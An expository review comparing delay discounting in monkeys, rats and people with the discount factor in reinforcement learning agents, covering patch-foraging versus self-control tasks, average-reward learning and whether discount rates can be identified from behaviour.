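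If monkeys misjudge the wait, making it more obvious should make them more patient. In *Explicit Information Reduces Discounting Behavior in Monkeys*, Pearson, Hayden and Platt (2010) found less apparent discounting when the animals had a cue for the length of the wait or received a small extra reward at the end of it.

The reason for the undercounting is less clear. Animals usually time intervals of seconds quite accurately, so *Rationalizing Decision-Making* questions whether poor timing fully explains it. The paper also notes that earlier experiments on the inter-trial interval did not find such a clear effect on choice. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* (2021) proposes that animals keep time more precisely while they can still influence their reward, and less precisely after it arrives. A simulation based on that idea reproduced the undercounting.

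People can take into account the wait that follows a reward, at least in simple cases. Carter and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group chose between 4 points at once and 10 points after 15 seconds, with each point worth a cent. Only one participant in that group ever chose the 10 points, and did so on only a third of trials. For a second group, a 15-second wait followed the 4 points, and every participant chose the 10 points on the vast majority of trials. Fitting standard discounting models would give very different discount rates for the two groups, although both came from the same population.

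Undercounting would also produce a patch effect, because in the patch task the wait becomes part of the delay to the next reward if the animal leaves. In his review *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, Hayden (2016) goes further, arguing that very little evidence supports reading a preference for the sooner reward as impulsivity and that the standard tasks may greatly overestimate how much animals discount.

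### Rats with the same bias in both tasks

The results from rats conflict. *Rats value time differently on equivalent foraging and delay-discounting tasks* (Carter and Redish, 2016) found that rats tolerated longer delays to the larger reward in a patch task than in a matched self-control task. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) found that rats were impatient in both kinds of task.

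Kane and colleagues used patches that gave less sugar water with each visit to the lever. An animal maximises its long-term reward rate by leaving when the next harvest would earn less per second than the animal's overall average. An impatient animal stays too long because a fresh patch takes longer to reach, whereas in Stephens and Anderson's task staying was the patient choice.

Across five experiments, the researchers changed one feature of the patches at a time and counted how many harvests the rats took before leaving. Eight rats did the first four experiments and another eight did the last.

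| Change | Effect on harvests per patch | Effect if rats maximised long-term rate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel between patches: 10 to 30 s | 1.9 more | More |
| Loss per harvest: 8 to 16 microlitres | 2.6 fewer | Fewer |
| All rewards and times doubled | 1.9 more | None |
| 3 s of the wait moved to before the reward | 2.3 fewer | None |
| Wait after the reward: 3 to 12 s | 1.4 fewer | Fewer |

The rats changed their behavior in the right direction whenever the best policy changed, but they stayed too long, by an average of 3.4 harvests in the travel experiment and 2.0 in the second experiment.

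The other rows help to show why. Rats overstayed more when the researchers doubled everything, whereas a dislike of leaving would have made them overstay equally in both conditions of every experiment. The doubling result could be explained if extra sugar water was worth less to the rats the more they got. But that would not explain why they left sooner when the researchers moved 3 seconds of waiting from after the reward to before it, since the amounts and the total time stayed the same.

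The rats could have produced that last result by simply undercounting the wait after a reward, but there is decent evidence against this. They left earlier when the wait grew from 3 to 12 seconds, and they overstayed by about the same amount in both conditions. If they failed to count a fixed share of the wait, they should have overstayed more when it was longer. However, the evidence comes from eight animals, and Kane and colleagues allow that some other distortion of time might fit.

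The eight rats from the final experiment then did a self-control task, in which they chose between 40 microlitres after 1 second and 40, 80 or 120 microlitres after 1 to 6 seconds. They became less willing to choose the second option as its delay grew, even in a version where every trial lasted equally long, so that waiting did not reduce their total reward. The effect of delay was more than a third weaker in that version, so the rats were taking some account of the time after the reward.

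One model gave the best fit in both kinds of task. Kane and colleagues call it quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and it averages a steep exponential curve and a shallow one:

$$V=A\left[\omega e^{-\beta d}+(1-\omega)e^{-\delta d}\right]$$

Here β is the steep rate, δ is the shallow rate and ω is the weight on the steep curve. The model adds up the discounted value of all future rewards, not just the next one. It has more parameters than most of its rivals, but it still scored better after the researchers penalised it for the extra parameters.

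These results contradict the strong claim that animals look impatient only because the self-control task confuses them. They don't directly contradict the patch effect, because Kane and colleagues did not match the long-term rates in their two tasks. Rats could choose better in a patch task than in a matched self-control task and still be somewhat impatient in both.

### Using a discount rate from one task to predict another

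*Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* (Blanchard and Hayden, 2015) directly tested whether a discount rate fitted in one task carries over to another. Four rhesus monkeys did a patch-foraging task and a self-control task in the same sessions, typically 500 patch trials, then 200 self-control trials, then more patch trials. Three of them already had long training in the self-control task, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their choices in it.

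In the self-control task, the fitted k ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so a reward lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. In the patch task, each harvest took 0.6 seconds and gave about 22 microlitres less than the one before, and leaving took 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds. A monkey that discounted as steeply as its k implied would be expected to stay far too long.

All four monkeys left much earlier than their k predicted. After the researchers excluded a few unusually early departures, three monkeys stayed slightly longer than was optimal and the fourth was indistinguishable from optimal. The formula for maximising long-term reward rate, which has no parameter to fit, predicted each monkey's departures better than that monkey's k did. The two measures of error differ slightly, since one compares reward rates and the other compares the discounted values of staying and leaving, but the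 monkeys' behaviour was far from what discounting predicted.

Blanchard and Hayden also tested whether a monkey stayed longer in patches on days when it discounted more steeply. The correlations were −0.22, 0.23, −0.30 and 0.24, and none was statistically reliable. This is weaker evidence than the failed prediction because the test could have missed a modest link. With 12 to 30 sessions per monkey, a correlation had to reach between 0.36 and 0.58 to be reliable.

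Kane and colleagues did the same kind of test on their eight rats, using the curve fitted to each task to predict choices in the other. For three rats, the foraging curve predicted self-control choices better than the self-control curve did. For all eight, the foraging curve was also the better predictor of foraging choices. So the foraging curve predicted choices in the other task fairly well, but the self-control curve did not.

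They suggest that earlier attempts failed because researchers had tried only single-parameter curves, and because they had mostly fitted self-control choices as if the animal considered only the next reward. Their own data don't support the second reason. For six of the eight rats, a self-control model based only on the next reward predicted foraging better than one that included all future rewards. Refitting the monkeys' choices with the two-part curve would test the first reason.

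In people, Seinstra and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.34 between the k fitted in the self-control task and the k fitted in the patch task. This correlation is hard to interpret because choices in the patch task barely constrain k. Staying and leaving bring equal amounts in that task, so the exact value of k affects only how consistently a person should choose the sooner option. The median k in the patch task was 1, the highest value any participant had.

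The same people also answered a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between hypothetical sums, such as a smaller amount today or a larger one in 7 to 186 days. Their k from the questionnaire did not correlate reliably with their k from either task (correlations of 0.21 and 0.16). The median k was about 0.01 per day in the questionnaire and 0.10 per second in the self-control task, which is several hundred thousand times steeper. €50 due in a week is worth about €47 today at the questionnaire rate and less than a tenth of a cent at the self-control rate.

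No simple correction would make a discount rate from a self-control task usable elsewhere, because the errors go in both directions. The monkeys left patches much sooner than their discount rates predicted, while the rats stayed longer than predicted by the curves fitted to their self-control choices.

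## How short-sighted policies arise in reinforcement learning

The designer of a reinforcement learning agent sets the discount factor γ, so researchers can test directly whether discounting causes a short-sighted choice by retraining the agent with a different value. It often does, but agents can also make such choices without any discounting, because they have learned too little or lack information.

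### From the discount factor to the policy

Training divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, acts and receives a reward R. It learns to maximise the discounted return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value of an action, written Q, is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. The agent doesn't know these values, so it estimates them. In Q-learning, a common method, every step of experience provides a target for the estimate:

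$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here r is the reward that just arrived, and the second term is γ times the agent's current estimate for the best action a′ in the next state s′. The agent updates its estimate for the chosen action by moving it a small part of the way towards the target. Through these targets, a later reward affects the estimates for earlier steps, one step back at a time, and its effect is multiplied by γ at each step.

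*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) gives an example in which an agent can go left for a reward of 0.5 now and another 0.5 one step later, or go right for nothing now and 2 one step later. With discount factor γ, going left is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ and going right is worth 2γ, so right is better only if γ is above 1/3. With γ = 0.3, the estimates settle at 0.65 for left and 0.60 for right. The policy picks the action with the higher estimate, so the agent goes left and collects a total reward of 1 instead of 2.

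After training, the network outputs 0.65 and 0.60 or, if the method trains a policy directly, a high probability of going left. Changing γ in the program's settings would no longer change its choices. If a tester moved the reward of 2 several steps further away, the network's response would depend on how it had generalised from training and might not follow any discount curve. Agents that search through possible futures before each move are an exception, because they may apply γ during the search.

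An agent can also go left because its training stopped too early. Suppose γ is 1, all estimates start at zero, and each update closes a tenth of the gap to the target. The immediate 0.5 raises the estimate for left on the first try. The 2 takes longer to affect the estimate for right, because it must first raise the estimate for the state in between. If the agent tries both branches equally often, left still has the higher estimate after eight tries of each, and right overtakes it on the ninth. An agent that stopped learning before then would look impatient even though its γ is 1.

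### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

A common rule of thumb, which *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) also uses, is that an agent's horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Another measure is the half-life, the delay that halves a reward's weight, which is ln 0.5/ln γ steps.

| γ | Horizon in steps | Half-life in steps | Horizon at 1 decision a second | Horizon at 10 decisions a second |
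|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 100 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 0.995 | 200 | 138 | 200 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 0.9998 | 5,000 | 3,465 | 83 minutes | 8 minutes |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count towards the return. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and a reward 100 steps away has 37% of the weight of an immediate one. If rewards arrive steadily, 37% of the return comes from beyond the horizon.

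The last two columns differ because γ applies per step, and a step can last any length of time. If the designer makes an agent decide more often without changing γ, the agent becomes less patient. Suppose it faces a one-off choice between two units of food after 5 seconds and four units after 60 seconds. With γ = 0.99 and one decision a second, it values them at 1.90 and 2.19, so it waits for the four units. With two decisions a second, the delays become 10 and 120 steps and the values become 1.81 and 1.20, so it takes the two units.

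To avoid this, designers can fix the horizon in seconds and calculate γ from it. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) does this for a simulated engine controller because the time between decisions varied across its experiments. Keeping a horizon of 100 seconds at ten decisions a second requires raising γ to 0.999. The horizon then covers 1,000 actions, compared with 100 at one decision a second, so it is harder for the agent to learn which actions led to a reward.

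### Why designers choose a factor below 1

One reason for discounting future rewards is mathematical. If the discount factor γ is below 1, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), whereas without discounting the sum is infinite. Discounting also guarantees that some standard methods of calculating values converge, as the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

Many tasks end, so their total reward is finite even without discounting. Researchers usually still train agents on the discounted return and then score them on total or average reward, as *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) points out. In these cases, designers use γ because it makes training work better, not to express how much anyone values the future.

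Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed one way in which it helps. A regulariser is anything that stops a learning program from fitting the accidents of its data too closely, typically a penalty on extreme estimates. They considered a standard method of estimating values and proved that lowering γ from the intended value γₑ has exactly the same effect as keeping γₑ and adding the penalty

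$$\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{2\gamma}\,V(s)^2$$

once the rewards and the size of each update are rescaled to match. V(s) is the estimated value of state s, so the penalty pulls large estimates towards zero. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 gives the penalty a weight of 0.05.

In experiments on 1,000 small random grid worlds, a lower γ made value estimates much more accurate when data were scarce. It helped less when the data covered some states much more than others, because the penalty barely affects states that the agent seldom visits. Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them on undiscounted reward. With all 200,000 steps, the best γ was around 0.99. With fewer steps, agents trained with a lower γ generally collected more total reward.

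Stability is another reason to use a lower γ. Each training target includes an estimate of later rewards, so errors pass backwards along with the rewards. If every target is wrong by the same small amount in the same direction, the errors add up to 100 times that amount with γ = 0.99 and 1,000 times with γ = 0.999. Tessler and Mannor trained a simulated one-legged robot with values of γ from 0.9 to 1 and scored it on total reward. It did best at about 0.99. With lower values it was short-sighted, and with higher values training became unstable.

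A low discount factor γ can greatly lower an agent's score. In one grid world, the agent loses 1 point per step, except in a puddle in the middle, where it loses 0.5. It loses 6.5 points on the best route to the goal. When γ is below about 0.7, an ordinary agent stays in the puddle and loses 11.

Tessler and Mannor also proved that, in tasks of fixed length, a designer can rewrite the rewards so that an agent with any γ above zero ranks its options by their original undiscounted total. An agent trained with γ = 0.9 on rewritten rewards could therefore value the original rewards without discounting them at all. To tell how far-sighted an agent is, a tester would need to know the training rewards as well as γ.

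### Does 0.99 still make sense?

These results date from 2020, and some researchers now use values of γ above 0.99 or shorten the chain of estimates. Most deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent values or policies, still relies on a single fixed γ, according to *AdaGamma* (2026).

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained agents to control a program that searches for a hidden string of bits. In each round, the agent decided how many candidate strings the program should try. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives a 100-step horizon, which is long enough to cover a good run on 50-bit strings (about 67 rounds) but not one on 100-bit strings (about 150 rounds).

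The table shows how many candidates the program tried per bit under the best policy from each setting. Lower is better.

| γ | 50 bits, plain reward | 300 bits, plain reward | 300 bits, shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.61 | 8.21 | 7.26 |
| 0.99 | 5.43 | 8.62 | 5.99 |
| 0.995 | 5.01 | 7.20 | 6.19 |
| 0.9998 | 4.93 | 6.13 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 4.93 | 6.03 | 6.28 |
| Best known policy | 4.93 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

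With the plain reward, raising γ from 0.99 to 1 brought a modest gain on short strings and a large one on long strings, as expected if the agent had been short-sighted. But subtracting a constant from every reward at γ = 0.99 worked equally well. This made actions the agent had already tried look worse than untried ones, so it explored more. At 0.99, agents with the plain reward tended to get stuck on trying as few candidates as possible, the least demanding choice in any one round. More exploration corrected this apparent impatience without a longer horizon. The constant penalty also gave agents a reason to finish sooner, so exploration may not be the whole explanation.

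Those agents used a form of Q-learning. Nguyen and colleagues also tried PPO, which trains the policy directly, but it still failed on the longer strings with a higher γ. They attribute this to returns varying much more from run to run without discounting.

Another option is to shorten the chain of estimates. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compares the usual one-step target with a target that adds up several actual rewards before it uses an estimate. γ was 1 in the experiment, so discounting could not affect the outcome. The longer targets worked better than the one-step method, which built up large errors over long tasks, and tuning its settings did not fix this.

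An agent can also change its horizon as it learns. *Q($\gamma_H$)* (2026) describes an agent that keeps separate estimates for several values of γ and moves from short horizons to longer ones as it becomes more confident. This helped most in two tasks where early learning needs a short horizon but the reward comes late, and helped little where one fixed γ already worked well.

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that lowering γ is impractical when a task is long and its only reward comes at the end. Even with γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than 1/20,000 of its undiscounted value.

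### Learning from average reward

Average-reward learning does without γ. The agent keeps a running estimate of its average reward per step, r̄, and subtracts it from each reward:

$$\text{target} = r - \bar r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The agent now subtracts r̄ at every step, whether the step comes before or after a reward. This is the opportunity cost from the theories of animal choice, except that the agent learns it.

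Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two units after 5 seconds and four after 60, with a 90-second inter-trial interval, and has been taking the two. It earns 2 units every 95 seconds, so r̄ is 0.021 units a second. Another small-reward trial would only match that average, so it breaks even. A large-reward trial takes 150 seconds, in which the agent would earn 3.16 units at its average rate, so choosing the four units puts it 0.84 ahead. The agent therefore correctly switches to the larger reward.

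A discounting agent can reach the same policy if its γ is high enough. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) relies on this when it scores discounting agents by their average reward. In the food example, an agent that discounts the whole stream of future trials needs a γ above about 0.9926 per second, which is about 0.9993 per step if it makes ten decisions a second.

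But values that close to 1 cause the learning problems described above. For tasks that never end, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) therefore argues for training on average reward directly. Designers have been slow to do this, partly because there are few deep learning methods for it.

### Agents that forage

Foraging is a good test of these causes because researchers can calculate when an agent should leave a patch. Wispinski and colleagues trained 12 agents, three at each of four values of γ. Each agent moved around a simulated field with two patches. The reward in a patch fell by 1% with every step the agent spent there, and the patch refilled when the agent entered the other one.

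The agents correctly stayed longer when the patches were further apart, but on average they left 15.8 steps later than they would have if they had maximised their long-term rate of reward. Discounting should have this effect, because an agent that leaves gives up some reward now for a richer patch later. For example, with the same 1% decline and a 50-step journey, the best time to leave is after about 86 steps without discounting and about 109 with γ = 0.99.

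The researchers then worked out when each agent should leave given its own γ. Measured against these times, the average error fell to 0.9 steps, too small to distinguish from zero. Agents with a γ closer to 1 also overstayed less. Since the researchers had set γ themselves, this is good evidence that discounting caused most of the overstaying.

Discounting didn't cause all of the agents' errors. Even after the correction for discounting, the agents stayed too long when patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early when they were 12 metres apart. These errors partly cancelled in the average. The calculation also used each agent's own travel time, so it could not detect time wasted travelling between patches.

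In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of declining patch in a two-dimensional game. One agent, DreamerV2, learned a model of its environment and trained its policy on futures simulated with that model. Its γ was 0.995, and it stayed somewhat too long at three or more of the four distances between patches. A PPO agent without such a model stayed far too long at all four distances.

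Fonseca and colleagues did not adjust the optimal stay for discounting. Their reward curve and distances imply that the best stay without discounting is between about 24 and 40 steps, and that a discount factor (γ) of 0.995 lengthens it by less than two steps, so discounting can explain only a very slight overstay. They suggest that DreamerV2 may have erred because it saw only part of the field and its policy chose actions partly at random.

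PPO's mistakes look more like incomplete learning. It stayed longest where the patches were closest together, whereas at any fixed γ the best stay gets longer as the journey between patches does. It also wandered between patches instead of going straight across. The agents trained for 1.5 million steps with untuned settings, versus 120 million steps for Wispinski and colleagues' agents, though this comparison is rough because the environments differ.

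*Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) simulates foragers that do not discount. Some patches start with 16 pieces of food and others with four, and a forager can't see which kind it is in. The pieces turn up at random times, and more slowly as the patch empties. The paper compares each forager's food intake with that of an ideal forager that can see which kind of patch it is in.

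| Forager | Share of the ideal intake |
|---|---|
| Bayesian forager, which updates its beliefs about the patch as it waits | 95–96% |
| Best rule based only on food found so far and time since the last piece | 95% |
| Best rule that leaves after a fixed time without food | 89% |
| Learner that finds a fixed waiting time by trial and error | 74–80% |

The losses in the table can be separated by cause. Not knowing the type of patch accounts for about five percentage points, since even the Bayesian forager loses that much. Using one fixed waiting time accounts for another six. The learner loses a further 9 to 15 points because it doesn't find the best waiting time. Kilpatrick and El Hady attribute this to its search, in which it tries different waiting times and keeps a score for each. The scoring may also contribute, because the learner averages the reward rate of each visit, so a short visit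 counts as much as a long one.

When the travel time changed after a forager had settled on a rule, a forager that kept its old rule lost more than a tenth of the food it could have had, because the best waiting time depends on how long the journey takes. The Bayesian forager only had to re-estimate what it could get elsewhere. But its advantage depends on a roughly correct model. If it believed that patches emptied much more slowly or quickly than they did, it did worse than a forager using the best fixed waiting time.

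### An illustration of impatience without discounting

An agent that has learned perfectly and does not discount can also be short-sighted. A hypothetical agent trains on thousands of patch tasks like the one with 25-cent payments, with amounts, delays and inter-trial intervals that vary from task to task. Each patch offers one decision to stay or leave. The designer trains the agent to maximize average reward, so the objective does not include γ.

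At each decision the agent observes only four numbers: the size and delay of the next reward if it stays, and the size and delay of the next reward if it leaves. The delay after leaving includes the inter-trial interval.

Those four numbers are all it needs, because the short-term rate rule always picks the better option in this kind of patch. Perfect training therefore produces a policy that makes the same choices as the rule. Even a tiny network could represent it, by scoring each option as

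$$\log(\text{amount}) - \log(\text{delay})$$

and picking the higher score.

The designer then stops training and gives the agent a self-control task with 25 cents after 5 seconds, 50 cents after 60 seconds and a 90-second interval. The scores are 1.61 and −0.18. The agent therefore takes the 25 cents every time, although the 50 cents would earn more. A tester who treated this as a one-off choice and fitted a constant discount factor would conclude that γ was below 0.9875 per second, although training used no γ.

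In the self-control tasks, the interval follows both payments, and the agent's four numbers no longer include it. The agent needs the interval as a fifth number and training on tasks in which it matters. Adding the number alone might not help, because the interval adds no information in patch training, so the network may not learn to use it. Training on self-control tasks with only the original four numbers would not work either, because for the same four numbers the better choice is the 50 cents when the interval is longer than 50 seconds and the 25 cents when it is shorter.

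The illustration depends on some assumptions about training. If both payments in every patch were equal, the agent could do just as well by always taking the sooner one, without learning to weigh size against delay. A real network might also respond unpredictably to a 5-second delay if its training had never included one that short. And if it had learned a general preference for staying, its choice could depend on which payment the tester presented as the "stay" option.

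No published experiment appears to test trained agents in both tasks. The artificial foragers described above faced only patches. A proper test would train agents in one task and test them in the other with learning switched off, because an agent that kept learning could discover that choosing the 50 cents earns more.

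## How to tell a discount rate from a rule or a limited plan

An experiment that trains agents in one task and tests them in the other needs choices where a discount rate and a learned rule would lead to different decisions. Such choices are harder to find than they seem, because we can learn little from a single task about how an agent weighs the future.

### Why one task does not fix a discount rate

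Suppose an agent moves between two states, X and Y. In X it can take one unit of reward and stay, or get nothing and move to Y. In Y it collects b units and returns to X. Each action takes one step. A tester sees the agent take the one unit every time.

With discount factor γ, taking the unit forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), and alternating between X and Y is worth γb/(1 − γ²). The agent therefore takes the unit whenever

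$$b<\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}$$

An agent with γ = 0.5 does this if b is 2.5, because its limit is 3. It is short-sighted, since alternating would earn it 1.25 units a step instead of 1. An agent with γ = 0.99 does the same if b is 1.5, because its limit is 2.01. But it isn't short-sighted, since alternating would earn it only 0.75 units a step. A tester who doesn't know what b is worth to the agent can't tell the two agents apart, however long they watch.

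An agent that varies its choices reveals more, but still not enough to identify its discount factor. In the standard model of noisy choice, an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value. Suppose the agent takes the unit in X 80% of the time. The tester can explain this with a reward of ln 0.8 for taking, ln 0.2 for moving and zero for collecting in Y. In this model, the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over its actions, which is zero in both states. The discount factor γ multiplies the value of the next state, so with these rewards every γ reproduces the 80% exactly.

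Rawat and Rust (2026) use this construction to show that the wrong rewards can fit an agent's choices perfectly. Their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, covers research in economics and machine learning on inferring what agents want from what they do, known in machine learning as inverse reinforcement learning. For an agent with two states and two actions in each, they count 11 unknown numbers across the discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs about what follows each action, while the choice probabilities supply only two numbers.

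Experimenters are in a better position because they set the rewards, but they don't control what those rewards are worth to the agent. Suppose an agent discounts at 1% per second and values an amount by its square root. If offered two units after 5 seconds or four after 60, it chooses the two units, because doubling the amount multiplies its value by only 1.41, while the extra 55 seconds divide it by 1.73. A tester who assumes that four units are worth twice as much as two will conclude that the agent discounts at more than 1.26% per second.

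Tannira and Bettencourt put the problem in general form. They write the value of a reward as its size at the time of collection multiplied by a discount, so waiting pays as long as

$$\text{growth rate of the reward} > \text{discount rate}$$

Only the difference between the reward's growth rate and the discount rate affects the choice, so slower growth looks like faster discounting. In one worked example, a reward grows in proportion to time and the agent discounts at a constant 5% per unit of time. The agent waits from time 15 to time 20 because the reward grows by 33%, more than the 28% needed to offset the discounting. It doesn't wait from time 20 to time 25, because the reward grows by only 25%. The delay and the discount rate are the same in both cases, but a tester who recorded only the delays would think the agent had become less patient. For the same reason, food that spoils should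 look more steeply discounted than money, even when an agent discounts both at the same rate.

Tannira and Bettencourt recommend that experimenters vary the reward's growth separately from the risk of losing it. They acknowledge leaving out the foreground–background structure of natural foraging, so their framework does not cover the possibility that the agent follows a rule and has no discount rate.

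### What further evidence can fix it

One test is to change something that affects only later payoffs and see whether present choices respond. Under one US drug plan, members approaching $2,510 in total drug costs for the year paid 25% of the cost of their drugs. Above $2,510, they paid the full cost until the total reached $5,726. A far-sighted member would cut back before the price rose, while a completely short-sighted one would carry on until it did.

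Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, worked out how much such evidence can establish. They assume that the agent has a constant γ, that its choices vary in a known way and that it correctly anticipates the consequences of its actions. In outline, their condition is

$$\text{change in the log-odds of a choice} = \gamma \times \text{change in what the future is worth}$$

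The value of the future depends on γ, so several values of γ can solve the equation. In one numerical example, the agent picks an option 50% of the time in one state and 49% in another, although the option's immediate reward is the same in both. Both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 fit these choices. The value of the future differs between the states by about 0.12 with the first γ and 0.042 with the second, and multiplying each difference by its γ gives about 0.04. The same weak response can therefore come from heavy discounting of a large difference or light discounting of a small one.

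This kind of evidence generally narrows γ to a finite list of values, provided the tester can rule out values extremely close to 1. The list shrinks to one value in problems where an action ends the task or resets the situation, so that earlier choices no longer matter. Leaving a patch is such a reset, which is a reason to include patch tasks in a test, although waits of unequal length complicate the mathematics.

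The same approach can also show that an agent has no constant γ. Each change that affects only later payoffs produces its own list of candidates, and the true γ must be on all of them. If no value appears on every list, at least one assumption is wrong, and the first one to doubt is that γ is constant.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, instead take γ as known and ask whether choices reveal the rewards. One policy is never enough, because a tester can assign any values to the states and find rewards that fit. Two policies are usually enough if the agents have the same rewards but different discount factors or sufficiently different environments. The policies then determine the rewards up to an added constant, unless no rewards fit both.

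The proof requires the kind of noisy choice described above and two problems that differ enough for a certain set of equations to have no unwanted solutions. The two-state example meets this condition with any two different values of γ, but if the values are close, small errors in the measured probabilities can cause large errors in the rewards inferred from them. The result is useful for artificial agents because their designer knows γ and can retrain them with a different value. It helps little when an agent's γ is unknown.

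Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, dropped the assumption that γ is known. They studied several experts who share rewards but discount at different rates. If the tester assumes the wrong discount factors, either no rewards fit the experts' choices or exactly one set does (up to a constant), and that set may be false. In their experiments with more than two experts, rewards that fit the choices existed for only a small range of discount factors. Rawat and Rust cite this work as showing that both the rewards and the discount factors can be identified, but Yao and colleagues report this as an empirical observation, not a theorem.

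A tester who can choose the environments can resolve more of the ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates ambiguity that further experiments can remove from ambiguity that they can't, such as the scale of the rewards. The scale is harmless, because doubling every reward changes no choice. New environments remove much of the remaining ambiguity because, as Rawat and Rust explain, reward functions that produce identical behaviour in one environment usually produce different behaviour once actions have different consequences. Switching from a self-control task to a patch task changes the consequences in this way.

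### When the discounting is not exponential

The results so far all assume a constant γ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) also covers agents that discount hyperbolically and planners that give full weight to rewards up to a certain step and none to later ones.

Their main example is a gym. An agent can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home. A member can exercise, for a reward of −16 followed by 30 one step later, or go home. A hyperbolic agent that gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to successive steps values joining and then exercising at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once it is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it would go home instead.

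Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces this conflict. Hyperbolic agents can handle it in three ways. A resolute agent joins and exercises anyway, a naive agent joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home and never joins. A tester who predicts what "a hyperbolic discounter" will do over several steps has to specify which kind.

The gym example can also distinguish a naive hyperbolic agent from a limited planner. The limited planner here counts this step and the next in full and ignores everything after that. Before joining, it counts a cost of 17 and no benefit, so it doesn't join. If the tester gives it a membership, it counts a cost of 16 and a benefit of 30, so it exercises. The naive hyperbolic agent pays to join and then doesn't exercise.

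Skalse and Abate's main theorems show that even unlimited observation of an agent that discounts non-exponentially does not reveal its rewards precisely enough to predict what an agent with the same rewards but a different discount curve would do. This holds in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, as long as the two curves treat the first step of delay differently. The ambiguity matters less when the experimenter sets the rewards and knows what they are worth to the agent. The theorems do not cover agents that maximise average reward.

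Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, studied agents that apply a one-off reduction β to everything in the future, on top of an ordinary discount factor δ. Choices usually identify both numbers in principle, but in practice researchers can estimate only the product βδ precisely, because β and δ have nearly the same effect on choices. Abbring et al. suggest building tests around preference reversals instead, and looking for agents that give up options in advance, as an agent might if it expected its preferences to reverse.

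### Four changes to a self-control task

Five agents choose repeatedly between one unit after 5 seconds and three units after 60 seconds, with an inter-trial interval of 10 seconds. Two discount and value only the next reward, as in most models that researchers fit to animals. One follows the short-term rate rule. One plans, counting every reward in the next 40 seconds in full and ignoring anything later. The last maximises its long-term rate. All five take the one unit, which is the best choice when the interval is this short.

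The table shows what each agent does after four separate changes.

| Agent | Both rewards 120 s later | Interval raised from 10 to 30 s | Later reward raised to 100 units | Patch version, 30 s interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounter, k = 0.045 | 1 unit | 1 unit | 100 units | Leaves |
| Hyperbolic discounter, k = 1 | 3 units | 1 unit | 100 units | Stays |
| Short-term rate rule | 3 units | 1 unit | 100 units | Stays |
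| Planner, 40 s deep | No preference | 1 unit | 1 unit | Leaves |
| Long-term rate maximiser | 3 units | 3 units | 100 units | Stays |

No single column separates all five agents. The four together separate every pair except the hyperbolic discounter and the short-term rate rule.

When both rewards are moved later, a switch to the larger one again rules out a constant k applied to the next reward but leaves several other agents possible. The rewards are now 125 and 180 seconds away, beyond the planner's window, so it might choose at random or always pick the option on the left. If it could choose again when the small reward was 30 seconds away, it would take the small reward. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) points out that planning over a window that moves forward with the agent leads to this kind of inconsistency, whereas planning up to a fixed end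 date does not. A tester should therefore check whether the agent knows when the session ends.

**A longer wait after the reward** changes the choice of only the long-term rate maximiser. *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules* defines the long-term rate so that a second counts the same wherever it falls in the trial, so adding 120 seconds after both rewards has the same effect on this agent as adding 120 seconds before them.

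A hyperbola fitted to such an agent has a k of 1 divided by the inter-trial interval. Here k falls from 0.1 to 0.033 per second, although the agent has not changed. A fitted k that changes with the interval therefore suggests that k does not describe a fixed trait. An exponential discounter that values all later trials can also respond to the interval if its γ is close enough to 1.

An agent that ignores the wait after a reward is harder to classify, because any agent that values only the next reward will ignore it, including both discounters in the table. Carter and colleagues cite animals' tendency to ignore these waits as support for the short-term rate rule, but the tendency is also consistent with discounting.

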